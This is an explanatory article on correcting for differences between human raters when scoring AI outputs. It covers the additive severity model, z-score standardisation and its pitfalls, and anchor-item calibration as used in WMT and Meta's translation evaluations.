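# Anchor items and per-rater scale correction in human evaluation of AI outputs

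## Why can scores from different raters not simply be averaged?

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people known as raters or annotators judge the work of AI systems, such as a translation, a summary, a synthetic voice or a live interview. Developers use the scores to compare systems, to follow one system over time and to train new ones. But raters use rating scales differently, so one may give a decent summary 6 out of 7 while another gives the same summary 4. Averaging each system's scores without correcting for these differences produces errors that collecting more scores does not fix. Per-rater correction is any adjustment of scores that depends on who gave them. Many such corrections rely on anchor items, which all raters score so that analysts can compare their scales.

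### Outputs, raters, criteria, scales

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a fairly typical dataset, which OpenAI released alongside its research on training models to summarise. Fifteen trained raters read summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences. Raters scored each summary they read from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The rubric for overall quality describes only 1 (terrible), 4 (okay, but with a lot of room for improvement) and 7 (excellent), so raters decide for themselves what separates a 5 from a 6.

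Few raters see every output, mainly because reading takes so long. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Raters for most languages marked each error in a translation as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. English to Japanese alone took 7,182 such annotations at about 89 seconds each, or close to 180 hours of work, which the organisers divided among 40 people in tasks of roughly an hour. Two raters scored each translated passage. The OpenAI data has even less overlap, with only 371 summaries scored by two or more people out of 6,312 ratings.

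WMT's official human scores for 2025 are plain averages of the passage scores, but the organisers also gave every rater the same control task so that researchers could model each rater's bias. WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" human evaluation for the following round. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tested such a design, showing up to four translations on screen at once, and ran every evaluation twice with different professional translators.

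### What a rater adds to a score

Psychologists and exam boards have catalogued raters' habits for about a century. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) collects much of that work. The Rasch model is a statistical model that estimates rater severity and the quality of the rated work together. A few of these rater habits matter most for AI outputs.

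Severity is how much lower a rater scores than others would for the same output. A severe rater gives a 3 to a summary that her colleagues would give a 4. Leniency is how much higher a rater scores than others would.

Scale use is how a rater spreads scores over the scale. On a 7-point scale, a rater who gives only 3s, 4s and 5s puts the best and worst outputs two points apart, while a rater who uses the whole scale puts them six points apart. Of the 15 raters in the OpenAI data, Rater 10 was severe and also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Most of the others rarely used the bottom of the scale and gave many 7s.

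Halo occurs when one impression of an output affects a rater's scores on every criterion. For example, a rater who enjoys a fluent summary might also give it a 7 for accuracy, without noticing an invented date. Halo is hard to detect afterwards because the summary may have deserved high marks on every criterion. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a manual page for a widely used program for analysing ratings, notes that to detect halo, the analyst needs to know the order in which the rater gave the scores.

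Drift is a change over time in how a rater scores. A rater who gave an answer a 5 in March might give an equally good one a 4 in June, after three months of reading better answers.

The last problem is random inconsistency. The same person may give the same output a 4 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday for no identifiable reason. Of the problems listed here, this is the only one that averaging handles well.

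### The additive model

The simplest useful description of a rating keeps only severity and random error:

score = quality of the output − severity of the rater + error

A system's average score equals its average quality, minus the average severity of the people who happened to score it, plus an average error. More scores shrink the error but not the severity term, so a thousand extra scores from one harsh rater yield a very precise estimate that is too low.

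When two systems are compared, the severity term cancels out if the same raters score both in the same proportions. Assigning raters at random also helps, but then the number of raters matters, not just the number of ratings. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of half a point, and four randomly chosen raters score each system, two equally good systems will typically end up about a third of a point apart by chance, however many outputs each rater scores.

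In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) found this problem in a live product, an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. They used the same equation, apart from the sign. One reviewer scored all the recordings from late March until 21 May 2026, when a second reviewer joined and took about half of every later batch. On the same batches, he scored 0.79 standard deviations below her. Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 after adjusting for the reviewers' severity. Over the whole period, the raw averages showed almost no improvement, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after adjustment.

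That conclusion does not depend on the correction, because the first reviewer scored every batch and her scores alone rose by 0.124 a month. But she cannot rule out that the interviews got easier, because the mix of candidates changed over the summer and the recordings contain no information about who they were.

The additive model is still a simplification, because a single measure of harshness can describe a rater poorly. In the nine batches that both reviewers scored, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, more variation than chance would produce. The gap also depended heavily on the criterion, with the second reviewer 1.40 standard deviations harsher on latency (how long the agent takes to reply) but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation. He was also less likely than the first reviewer to flag a critical failure.

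### Two raters, two outputs, no answer

Suppose Rater A gives output X a 4 and Rater B gives output Y a 3. Neither has seen the other's output. Leave random error aside and take Rater A's severity as zero. The scores then fit all of these situations equally well:

| Severity of Rater B | Quality of X | Quality of Y | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | X |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | neither |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Y |

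Statisticians call this an identification problem. There are two observed scores and four unknowns (two qualities and two severities), so every row of the table fits the data equally well. Collecting more scores does not resolve the ambiguity if A still reads only X's system and B only Y's.

A shared item can show which row is right. If Rater B also scores X and gives it a 3, then B is one point harsher than A, the middle row is right, and the two outputs are equally good. A single shared item is weak evidence, since random inconsistency can easily amount to a point, so evaluators need several. Not every pair of raters has to share items. If A and B share none but Rater C has scored some outputs from each, C links them. An assignment that links all raters, directly or through a chain of other raters, is called a connected design.

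The evaluator could instead assume that A and B are equally severe, or that they received equally good batches of outputs and any difference in their averages must therefore come from the raters. Either assumption produces an answer, but the evaluator cannot test it with these two scores.

Even a connected design recovers only differences in quality and severity. If every output's quality and every rater's severity rose by one point, every score would stay the same. So Zhang and Esposito can tell how far apart their two reviewers are, but not which one is right. They also can't separate a real change in the agent from a drift in standards that both reviewers share.

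All this assumes that raters differ by a constant, which may not be true. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) let each rater use any scale that gives better items higher scores. One rater's 0.2 might match another's 0.1, while the first rater's 0.3 matches the other's 0.9. They prove that with two raters scoring one item each, no deterministic rule for picking the better item beats a coin toss for every possible pair of scales.

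If items are assigned to raters at random, a rule that itself involves chance can identify the better item more often than a coin flip. Suppose X is truly one point better than Y, and Rater B is two points harsher than Rater A. If A gets X, then X leads by three points. If A gets Y, then Y leads by one. The gap is wider when the higher-scoring item is the better one, and Wang and Shah show that some version of this holds for any pair of scales. Their rule therefore picks the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap. For a gap of *g* points, one version uses ½(1 + *g*/(1 + *g*)), which is right about 56% of the time in this example. This is a small advantage, and anyone holding one particular pair of scores still does not know which output is better.

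### How far apart raters are

The best-known figure comes from speech synthesis, where listeners rate voice samples from 1 to 5 and researchers report the average as a mean opinion score. In *Bias and Statistical Significance in Evaluating Speech Synthesis with Mean Opinion Scores*, Rosenberg and Ramabhadran (2017) reanalyzed 46 earlier listening tests. On average, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring raters in a test differed by more than 2 points, which is over half the scale's 4-point range. This figure is nearly a decade old and compares only the two most extreme raters in each test, so a typical pair differed by less. It is still far larger than the quality differences many evaluations try to detect. In the more recent interview data, the batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%.

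Raters can agree much more closely than they did in the listening tests. In one collection of student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while language models scoring the same essays were spread over 15 to 33% of it. Training probably explains a good part of the contrast between the human groups. Testing companies keep large pools of experienced essay raters and drill them on a rubric. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that AI developers often hire crowd workers, or experts on short contracts. With a small pool, one or two unusual raters can move the result.

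How much raters differ also depends on what they are asked. The two interview reviewers barely differed on whether the video froze, but they differed a lot on how long a pause is too long, which is a matter of degree rather than an event.

### Scale differences and real disagreement

Raters may agree about which outputs are better but give them different scores. This is a difference in scale, and correction should remove it. Raters may also disagree about what good work is, and correction should not remove that difference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually sorted examples from two datasets in which people had preferred different answers from a language model. Raters disagreed about how long an answer should be, how it should be laid out, matters of taste, and when a model should refuse. Adjusting scales cannot reconcile a rater who wants three sentences with one who wants three pages,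 and an evaluation that made them appear to agree would discard real information about its users. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a paper on measures of agreement, warns against treating low agreement as proof of bad data.

Comparing how raters rank the same outputs helps to distinguish differences in scale use from real disagreement. Shifting or stretching a rater's scale doesn't change the ranking, but real disagreement reverses part of it. The usual correlation coefficient is also unaffected by shifts and stretches. In WMT's control task, the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.28 among the 40 English–Japanese raters, 0.17 for Maasai, and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Subtracting each rater's severity would not raise the low figures, which must come from inconsistency, real disagreement, or control items too similar in quality for anyone to rank reliably.

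Sometimes the pattern of disagreement over time separates ambiguous items from tired raters. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examines people labelling political text in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Raters often confused negative with neutral from the first batch to the last, because indirect criticism in Setswana falls between the two labels. In the later batches, confusion rose across *all* pairs of labels, which looks much more like fatigue than ambiguity.

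Harsh use of the scale is sometimes hard to distinguish from a real difference in judgement. A reviewer who marks down slow replies may be using the scale harshly, or he may hold a reasonable view about how long a job candidate should have to wait. The additive model has one term for both. It would also treat an expert who catches mistakes that her colleagues miss as severe, and correction would then push her scores up towards theirs.

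Any correction therefore needs something the raters have in common. What shared information is enough to determine the scale, and does a scale determined on familiar outputs still hold for new kinds of output?

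## What does standardising each rater's scores fix, and what does it erase?

The simplest per-rater correction needs no shared items. The analyst takes one rater's scores, subtracts that rater's average from each, and divides by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the average:

z = (x − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

Here *x* is the original score, and the result is a z-score. Each rater's z-scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardising removes severity, because a rater who takes ten points off every score also has an average ten points lower. It also removes some differences in scale use, since a rater who stays between 3 and 5 ends up with the same spread as one who ranges from 1 to 7.

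Suppose Rater A gives three translations 80, 90 and 100, and Rater B gives the same three 40, 50 and 60. Their averages are 90 and 50, and both standard deviations are about 8.2, so standardising turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. This is the right result, because the raters differ only in that B is 40 points harsher.

### The assumption of equal work

Suppose instead that A and B are equally severe, but A scored three translations from a strong system and B scored three from a weak one. The raw scores are the same as before, so the z-scores are too, and the two systems tie despite a real gap of 40 points. Standardising treats every difference between raters' averages as a difference in severity, which is only safe if they all saw equally good work.

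In the additive model, a rater's average score equals the average quality of the outputs she scored minus her severity. Subtracting that average from one of her scores cancels her severity, but leaves the output's quality relative to the average quality of the outputs she scored. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second assumption, that all raters saw equally varied work. If one rater's outputs range from gibberish to excellent, her standard deviation is large and the division shrinks every difference between her scores. If another rater saw only good translations of similar quality, the division magnifies the small differences between her scores, including random ones.

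A mild imbalance in which rater sees which system does little harm. Suppose raters A and B score the same number of outputs, a share *p* of A's outputs comes from the strong system, and the same share of B's comes from the weak one. Subtracting each rater's mean then shrinks the gap between the systems to 4*p*(1 − *p*) of its true size. With a 60/40 split, 96% of the gap survives. With 90/10, only 36% does, and if each rater sees only one system, the gap disappears.

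Standardising can also erase progress. In Zhang and Esposito's job-interview data, the second reviewer joined in late May and scored none of the earlier recordings. Standardising each reviewer's scores separately would set both averages to zero, even though the first reviewer's covers the whole period and his covers only the later interviews. If the agent had improved by then, some of that improvement would be removed as if it were leniency on his part. Standardising each batch of recordings separately would be worse, because every batch would average zero and any trend in the averages would disappear.

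WMT used z-scores for years, and in 2018 its design roughly met the assumption of equal work. Raters scored isolated sentences in batches of 100, and the standard batch aimed for equal proportions from every system. In 2019 WMT began showing raters whole documents, which made the scores more meaningful because some errors are visible only in context. But the organisers filled each batch by drawing documents at random from a pool of all systems' translations, without trying to cover every system, which made standardisation less safe.

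### Seventeen raters, one set of translations

Raters normally score different translations, so a difference between two raters' scores could come from the raters or from the translations. WMT removed that ambiguity in 2022 by giving all raters in six language pairs the same set of up to 100 segments (here, sentences), in the same context and order. Knowles and Lo analysed the results in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (2024). The raters scored each segment on a slider from 0 to 100 with seven tick marks, four of them labelled, from "nonsense" to perfect meaning and grammar.

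| Language pair | Raters | Median rank correlation between two raters | Median number of further batches per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 16 | 0.48 | 4.5 |
| English–Croatian | 13 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Chinese–English | 12 | 0.40 | 7 |
| English–Japanese | 17 | 0.25 | 4 |
| English–German | 14 | 0.19 | 6 |
| English–Chinese | 8 | 0.14 | 18 |

One of the 17 English–Japanese raters never scored below 52, while most of the others gave at least some scores under 25. Z-scores are meant to correct this kind of apparent leniency and narrow range, but they only help if the rater orders the translations similarly to other people. This rater's rank correlation with one colleague was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Standardising cannot raise that correlation, but it would widen the spread of the rater's scores and so give more influence to judgements that at least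 one colleague did not share.

That colleague used the slider almost as a three-point scale. Of 100 scores, 53 fell between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34. These clusters are at the slider's tick marks. In earlier years the marks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and raters who clustered their scores did so around those.

Z-scores keep the shape of a distribution, so three clusters remain three clusters. This rater's mean is about 79 and the standard deviation about 24, so even a score of 100 becomes only about +0.9. An excellent translation can get +2 or more from a colleague whose scores follow a bell curve. Averaging the two raters' z-scores as if they were on one scale favours whichever system happened to have its best translations scored by the colleague.

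The most extreme rater gave only five different scores: 83 twice, 84 eighteen times, 85 fifty-one times, 86 twenty-seven times and 87 twice. The standard deviation is about 0.78, so standardising turns a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. Knowles and Lo note that a point on such a slider may be just six pixels wide. Perhaps this rater saw fine differences between translations and expressed them in tiny movements. It seems at least as likely that the rater thought every translation deserved about 85 and moved the slider imprecisely.

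Knowles and Lo compared the histograms by eye and found that most raters' scores kept roughly the same range, shape and degree of clustering in later batches. A rater's scores on a small shared set can therefore reveal a good deal about how they will score afterwards.

### When a rater's own order changes

For some language pairs, WMT computed a separate mean and standard deviation for each batch instead of standardising over all of a rater's work. This can reverse the order of a rater's own scores. Suppose a rater gives one translation 70 in a weak batch with an average score of 60, and another translation 75 in a strong batch with an average of 85. If both batches have a standard deviation of 10, the 70 becomes +1 and the 75 becomes −1, so the corrected scores favour the first translation even though the rater preferred the second.

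To measure how much standardising by batch reorders a rater's scores, Knowles and Lo computed the rank correlation between each rater's original and standardised scores. The correlation would be exactly 1 if scores were standardised over all of a rater's work, because that preserves their order. With batch-level z-scores, it was mostly above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76.

Reordering can be correct. If the rater had become harsher between the two batches, her 75 might understate quality, or her 70 overstate it, and a batch-level correction would fix some of that. But a batch's average depends on both the rater's mood and the quality of the batch, and the two effects cannot be separated in the 2022 data.

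### Taking the mean from shared items

Knowles and Lo recommend computing each rater's mean and standard deviation on the shared set of translations, then using them to standardise that rater's other scores. Because every rater scored the same translations in the shared set, differences between their averages on it cannot come from translation quality.

This fixes the example of the strong and weak systems. Suppose A and B, who are equally severe, also score three shared translations and both give them 50, 60 and 70. Each rater's scores on the shared translations have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8.2. Standardised with these values, A's scores of 80, 90 and 100 become +2.4, +3.7 and +4.9, while B's 40, 50 and 60 become −2.4, −1.2 and 0. The strong system is still ahead by 4.9 standard deviations on average, which corresponds to the original 40 points.

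The accuracy of the estimate depends on the shared set. If two raters' scores each have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate at 0.25, the English–Japanese median, the difference between their averages over 100 independent segments has a standard error of about 2.4 points. That is precise enough to identify a rater who is 20 points too harsh, but not to distinguish two raters who differ by three points. Sentences from the same document are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

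The composition of the set also matters. If it contained only superb and terrible translations, most raters would give scores at both extremes, whatever their usual habits. Knowles and Lo suggest choosing the set by hand to cover the expected range of quality. They also left deliberately damaged control sentences out of the averages, since most raters score those close to zero.

For raters who completed many batches, the average over all their work was usually close to their average on the shared set, so it made little difference which one was used. Individual batches varied much more. Raters who do only a little work therefore need the shared set most, but it also takes up a larger share of their work. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 segments beyond the shared set, so the shared set made up about a ninth of their work. For English–Chinese, the median was 3,600 segments and the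 share was under 3%.

### Medians and ranks

Means and standard deviations are sensitive to outliers. If a rater gives five translations 78, 80, 82, 84 and 86, the average is 82 and the standard deviation is 2.8. If the 78 were instead a 0, for a translation in the wrong language, the average would drop to 66.4 and the standard deviation would rise to 33. The difference between 80 and 86 would shrink from more than two standard deviations to less than a fifth of one.

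The median (the middle score) and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) avoid this. They are 82 and 4 in both versions of the example. Knowles and Lo mention this pair as an alternative to the usual z-score. However, if more than three quarters of a rater's scores are identical, the interquartile range is zero and the division is impossible. The method also still assumes that raters scored outputs of equal quality, unless the analyst computes the median and range on shared items.

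A more radical option is to keep only the order in which each rater placed the outputs. Ranks remove every distortion that preserves order, including the differences in the shape of raters' score distributions that z-scores leave behind. But they also remove the size of every difference, so a translation that beats its neighbour narrowly looks the same as one that beats it by 50 points. The three-cluster rater's scores give little usable order, since the slider positions within a cluster probably mean nothing. Ranks also fail on the strong and weak systems in the same way as z-scores. A's translations come first, second and third in A's pile, and B's do the same in B's, so the systems tie.

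### Whether the numbers carry anything beyond the order

Wang and Shah proved that scores can carry information beyond each rater's ranking, even when raters' scales are arbitrary. They used the case of two raters who score one output each. Their result refutes a common argument for using ranks, which is that arbitrary scales make only the order within each rater meaningful.

When two raters score one output each, the ranks contain no information about which output is better, because each rater has only one output to rank. A method that uses only ranks is therefore right half the time, by chance. Z-scores don't help either, since each rater's mean is the score itself and the standard deviation is zero. But Wang and Shah's randomised rule, which uses the size of the gap between the two scores, is right more than half the time when outputs are assigned at random. So the raw scores contain information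 that the ranks lack, even if an adversary chose the raters' scales.

The advantage can be tiny. If Rater B in the earlier example were twenty points harsher than Rater A, instead of two, the rule would be right only 50.1% of the time. The proof is a reason not to discard scores on principle, but it doesn't provide a usable correction. To correct the scores, evaluators need either an assumption about how raters' scales differ or some outputs that several raters have scored.

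### What translation evaluators do now

The 2025 WMT scores are plain averages, so any protection against harsh raters has to come from how the organisers assigned the work. Kocmi and colleagues put several systems' translations into every hour-long task, which spreads a harsh rater's effect across systems. One person scored all of Czech–German, so the problem does not arise there. English–Japanese had 40 raters, and the systems in second to sixth place were only 2.1 points apart. If one of those systems got an extra 5% of its scores from raters who are 20 points harsher than the rest, its average would fall by one point.

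The significance test for the ranking compares two systems on the same source passages. This cancels out differences in passage difficulty, but not in rater severity if different people scored the two translations. Kocmi and colleagues rescaled their automatic metrics, using the median and a percentile range so that a few very poor systems would not distort the result. They did not rescale the human scores, although the shared control task would have allowed it.

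Z-scores remain common elsewhere in translation research. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applies them to scores calculated from the errors that experts mark, with penalty points based on each error's type and severity. Raters can still differ in how many errors they mark, so their scores need a common scale even without a slider.

*SSA-COMET* (2025), which concerns automatic scoring of translations for African languages, converts each rater's scores to z-scores before training. It then rescales them from 0 to 1, using the averages of the 800 highest and 800 lowest z-scores across all languages as the end points. The stated aim for the test data is to make scores comparable across raters and language pairs. But if each rater works in a single language, every language ends up with an average z-score of zero, even one where nearly all the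 translations are bad. The scores can then be used to compare translations within a language, but not to tell which languages the systems handle worse. Comparing languages requires a shared reference point, such as the calibration set that researchers at Meta built for this purpose.

WMT's planned contrastive evaluation for 2026 changes the scale before raters score, rather than correcting their scores afterwards. *Contrastive ESA* tested a scale with steps of five points and a description for each of five bands. This is close to another of Knowles and Lo's suggestions, that organisers tell raters explicitly how to use the numbers. In a small test that changed only the instructions and the interface, the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. In a larger test with a different group of raters, the difference was 20.0 points with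 one translation on screen and 17.0 with three.

Seventeen points is still far more than the gaps between good systems. Much of it comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves, which no adjustment for severity can remove. In the three-translation setting, when the same person scored the same translation twice, the two scores differed by 10.5 points on average.

Another change planned for 2026 makes standardising riskier. WMT announced that it would sample weaker systems less and less as the scores came in. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules of this kind. One samples each system in inverse proportion to its current rank, so that with ten systems the leader gets ten times as many new scores as the last, even when it is already clearly ahead. Anyone who starts rating late will therefore see mostly strong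 systems, and standardising would lower their scores as if they were lenient, when in fact the outputs were better.

Plain averages have the opposite problem, because a harsh rater who joins late would mainly lower the scores of the strong systems. Zouhar and colleagues correct for item difficulty by modelling each score as the system's quality plus the item's difficulty plus random error, but their model has no term for the rater.

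*In the Blind* (2026), an outside analysis of the human scores that WMT released in August and September 2026, avoided the issue by restricting its comparisons. Because systems had been scored on overlapping but different subsets, it compared them only where both had scores. The analysis also covers a set of machine-made reference translations, which raters scored alongside the competing systems and the work of human translators. It checked whether rater severity could explain why these references scored lower than the human ones. They scored 6.4 points below human translations from scratch when the same person had scored both, and 5.3 points below when different people had. Against machine translations that humans had corrected, the gaps were 5.1 and 6.2 points. Severity explains little of the deficit, since it remains when one rater scored both. A comparison within one rater needs no correction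 for severity, but it can use only the passages for which that rater happened to score both versions.

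## How do anchor items put raters on a common scale?

Anchor items, like Knowles and Lo's shared translations, let researchers measure a rater's severity without assuming that all raters saw equally good work. They usually also have consensus values, which keep corrected scores on the original scale, so a corrected 4 out of 5 still matches the rubric's description of a 4.

### From anchor scores to a correction

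Evaluators first choose anchors that span the range of quality. A rater may be generous to mediocre outputs but strict about good ones, and uniformly excellent anchors would not reveal that.

The evaluation team then sets the anchor items' consensus values, usually by averaging the scores of trusted raters from an earlier round. If those raters were all somewhat harsh, the consensus values will be too low, and so will everyone's corrected scores. This doesn't affect comparisons between systems, but it matters if a developer wants to know whether a system has reached, say, 4 out of 5.

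Every new rater scores the anchors, ideally mixed in among ordinary outputs. The analyst works out how far the rater's average on the anchors is from the average consensus value and shifts all her other scores by that amount:

corrected score = original score + (average consensus value − rater's average on the anchors)

Suppose five anchors have consensus values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.0, and a rater gives them 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, which average 3.2. The analyst subtracts the 0.2 difference from all the rater's other scores, so a 4 becomes 3.8.

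A shift corrects severity but not scale use. Suppose a rater's scores average 2.5 on anchors with a consensus value of 2, and 3.5 on an equal number of anchors with a consensus value of 4. Her overall average is exactly right, so her shift is zero, yet she shrinks a two-point difference to one point. A straight line through the two pairs of values fixes this. Its slope is (4 − 2)/(3.5 − 2.5) = 2, and it must turn 2.5 into 2, so the correction is:

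f(x) = 2x − 3

The line keeps her 3 at 3 and raises her 3.5 to 4. But it turns a 5 into a 7, which is off the five-point scale, so it is only trustworthy between the anchors that determined it. It also doubles every difference between her scores, including those due to chance.

### How many anchors are enough

In the five-anchor example, the whole 0.2 shift comes from one anchor that the rater scored 4 instead of 3. She may be slightly lenient, or she may have misread one sentence.

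The uncertainty in a rater's estimated shift depends on the residual deviation *s*, which is how far her score for a single anchor typically lies from the consensus value once her average shift is removed. With *n* independent anchors, the standard error of the estimated shift is *s*/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many anchors. If *s* is 0.8 points, the standard error is 0.16 points with 25 anchors and 0.08 with 100.

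Scoring more ordinary outputs does not reduce this error, because the analyst applies the same estimated shift to all of the rater's scores. A correction can therefore make scores less accurate. If raters' severities vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, correcting with 25 anchors reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.16. If the raters are well trained and their severities vary by only 0.1, the same correction raises the typical error from 0.1 to 0.16, and it would take more than 64 anchors to reduce the error at all.

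Fitting a line takes even more anchors, because its slope is uncertain too. If the rater in the second example scored 50 anchors at each of the two levels, the standard error of a corrected score would be about 0.16 in the middle of her range and about 0.36 when she gives a 4. A shift based on the same 100 anchors would have a standard error of 0.08 at every score. This is a good reason to prefer the shift unless raters clearly differ in how they spread their scores.

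Anchors also cost time. At the speed of WMT's English–Japanese raters, 100 anchors would take each person about two and a half hours.

### Meta's calibration set

In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), Licht, Gao and colleagues at Meta used anchors to compare translation quality across languages. Meta wanted to know which language pairs its systems translated well enough for real use. Random assignment can't solve this problem because someone who rates Zulu translations usually can't rate Hindi ones. The two groups of raters therefore have no translations in common, but both read English.

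The anchors were 1,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair contained a machine translation and a human translation of the same original. Raters scored how closely the two sentences matched in meaning on a 1-to-5 scale called XSTS, where a 4 means the sentences are paraphrases of each other. Licht and colleagues chose 200 pairs for each score, using only pairs whose scores several earlier raters had agreed on. Professional translators then used the same scale to judge machine translations between English and 14 other languages, in both directions.

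Licht and colleagues corrected the scores with one shift per language pair, although the paper introduces the method as a correction for each rater. They took the median of the raters' scores for each item, then averaged these medians over the anchors to compute the shift. This removes differences in severity between the Zulu group and the Hindi group, but not between two Zulu raters.

The Bulgarian group was harsh on the anchors, so the correction raised its average for translation into English from 3.70 to 4.19 and moved Bulgarian from tenth place to seventh. The Slovenian group was lenient, and its average fell from 4.88 to 4.47. The Portuguese average barely changed, but Portuguese rose from fifth place to second. Licht and colleagues found this ranking more plausible because Portuguese is close to English and the systems had 57 million sentence pairs of Portuguese training data.

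Other odd results remained, such as Sindhi still scoring higher than Bulgarian for translation into English, although it had 420,000 training pairs and Bulgarian had 51 million. For translation from English, Sindhi came last, with 1.94. The same group of raters judged both directions and received the same shift for both, so the correction could not change the gap between the two directions.

Licht and colleagues also measured how well the averages correlated with spmBLEU, an automatic score based on how many short sequences of word pieces a translation shares with a human one:

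| What the correction holds fixed | Into English | Out of English | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original scores) | 0.897 | 0.711 | 0.797 |
| Calibration set | 0.946 | 0.772 | 0.854 |
| Human translations | 0.926 | 0.749 | 0.834 |
| Calibration set and human translations | 0.934 | 0.757 | 0.839 |

The method in the last row corrects scores with a line instead of a shift. The line's second fixed point is the average score that raters gave to professional human translations, which Licht and colleagues set to 4.687 for every language. Adding this point made the correlation lower than with the calibration set alone. They argue that a rater's harshness towards excellent translations does not reliably predict how she treats mediocre ones. The method also assumes that human translations are equally good in every language. For translation from Georgian into English, it produced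 an average score of 0.90, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

### Why an automatic score is a weak test

A higher correlation with spmBLEU is only modest evidence that the correction worked. Licht and colleagues call BLEU scores "notoriously meaningless". The scores depend on how literal the human reference is, and they tend to be lower for target languages with many word forms, regardless of translation quality. The most convincing part of the result is that the correlation also rose for translation into English, where this problem is smaller because every system's output was scored against the same English references.

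It is also somewhat circular to judge human scores by how well they correlate with automatic scores, because researchers trust automatic scores for correlating with human ones. The correlation also stays the same if every corrected score is half a point too high, although an error like that could change whether Meta considers a language pair good enough to use.

There are also only 28 data points, one for each language and direction. A correlation of 0.797 from 28 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.90. The comparison between 0.797 and 0.854 is more precise than this interval suggests, because both numbers come from the same translations. It could still depend on a few languages.

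A more direct test would have two separate groups of raters score the same translations. If the correction works, it should bring the two groups' average scores closer together.

### One standard for two tasks

The anchor task was to compare two English sentences, whereas the raters' main task was to compare a sentence with its translation in another language. Licht and colleagues call this difference a fair objection to their method, but assume that raters apply the same standards to both tasks.

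This could easily fail. A Zulu translator may miss a subtle difference between two English sentences but notice the same kind of difference at once in Zulu. She would then look lenient on the English anchors, and the correction would lower her Zulu scores, which were already right.

Some of the paper's own results suggest this. In an earlier experiment with six languages, some raters compared two English sentences while others compared a translation with its source. The raters who compared English sentences agreed with each other more, but they had great difficulty telling human translations from the better machine translations, even in cases where raters who saw the source could.

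Large shifts also tended to over-correct. When Licht and colleagues capped the shifts at between 0.5 and 1.0 points, the correlation with automatic scores rose. This is probably because a group that was extremely harsh on the English pairs was less extreme in its real work. A shortage of anchors can't be the reason, since with 1,000 anchors and a residual deviation of 0.8, the standard error is only about 0.03. The evidence of over-correction also comes from automatic scores, so it deserves the same caution.

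Their remedy was a "moderated" correction that weakens large shifts and also keeps scores on the scale. If α is the ordinary shift and *x* the original score, the formula for a harsh group is:

corrected score = x + tanh(α) × tanh(5 − x)

Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and never exceeds 1. For a lenient group, tanh(x − 1) replaces tanh(5 − x). Suppose a harsh group averages 2.7 on anchors whose consensus values average 3.0, so α is 0.3. If the group gives a system 4.8, the ordinary shift produces 5.1, which is off the scale, and the moderated version produces 4.86. A score of 3 becomes 3.29, nearly the full correction.

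The formula undercorrects harsh ratings of strong systems. If this group gives 4.5 to a system that deserves 4.8, the moderated correction raises the score only to 4.63, so more than half of the harshness remains. Licht and colleagues wanted to avoid overstating quality near the top of the scale. But they also point out that small differences matter most there, and harsh raters would hide some of them.

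### What became of the method

Meta used the moderated correction the same year in a much larger evaluation, with 86 translation directions and up to 292 raters (*No Language Left Behind*, 2022). The correction raised the rank correlation with a similar automatic score from 0.625 to 0.710. The researchers tried several formulas, including the plain shift, and all improved the correlation by similar amounts, so having shared items seems to have mattered more than the choice of formula. They also measured each group against the average of all groups on the anchors, rather than against scores from earlier raters. That average was 3.01, so the change made little difference, but this method could not have detected a drift shared by all groups.

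Later projects used fewer anchors. For *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a speech translation system, Meta mixed 500 anchors in with the ordinary items. The researchers suggested that 50 to 100 would be enough to identify badly calibrated groups of raters to exclude or retrain. *IndicTrans2* (2023), which evaluated translation for Indian languages, used only 50 of Meta's pairs. With a residual deviation of 0.8, 50 pairs determine one rater's shift to within about 0.11.

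By 2026, anchors were mostly used to screen raters. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), translation agencies returned 20 anchor scores with each batch, and Meta's staff compared them with prepared reference scores and read the raters' comments. The final score for a sentence was simply the median of three ratings. Twenty anchors estimate one rater's harshness with a standard error of about 0.18, which is precise enough to detect a rater who is a full point too harsh but not to justify a correction of 0.2.

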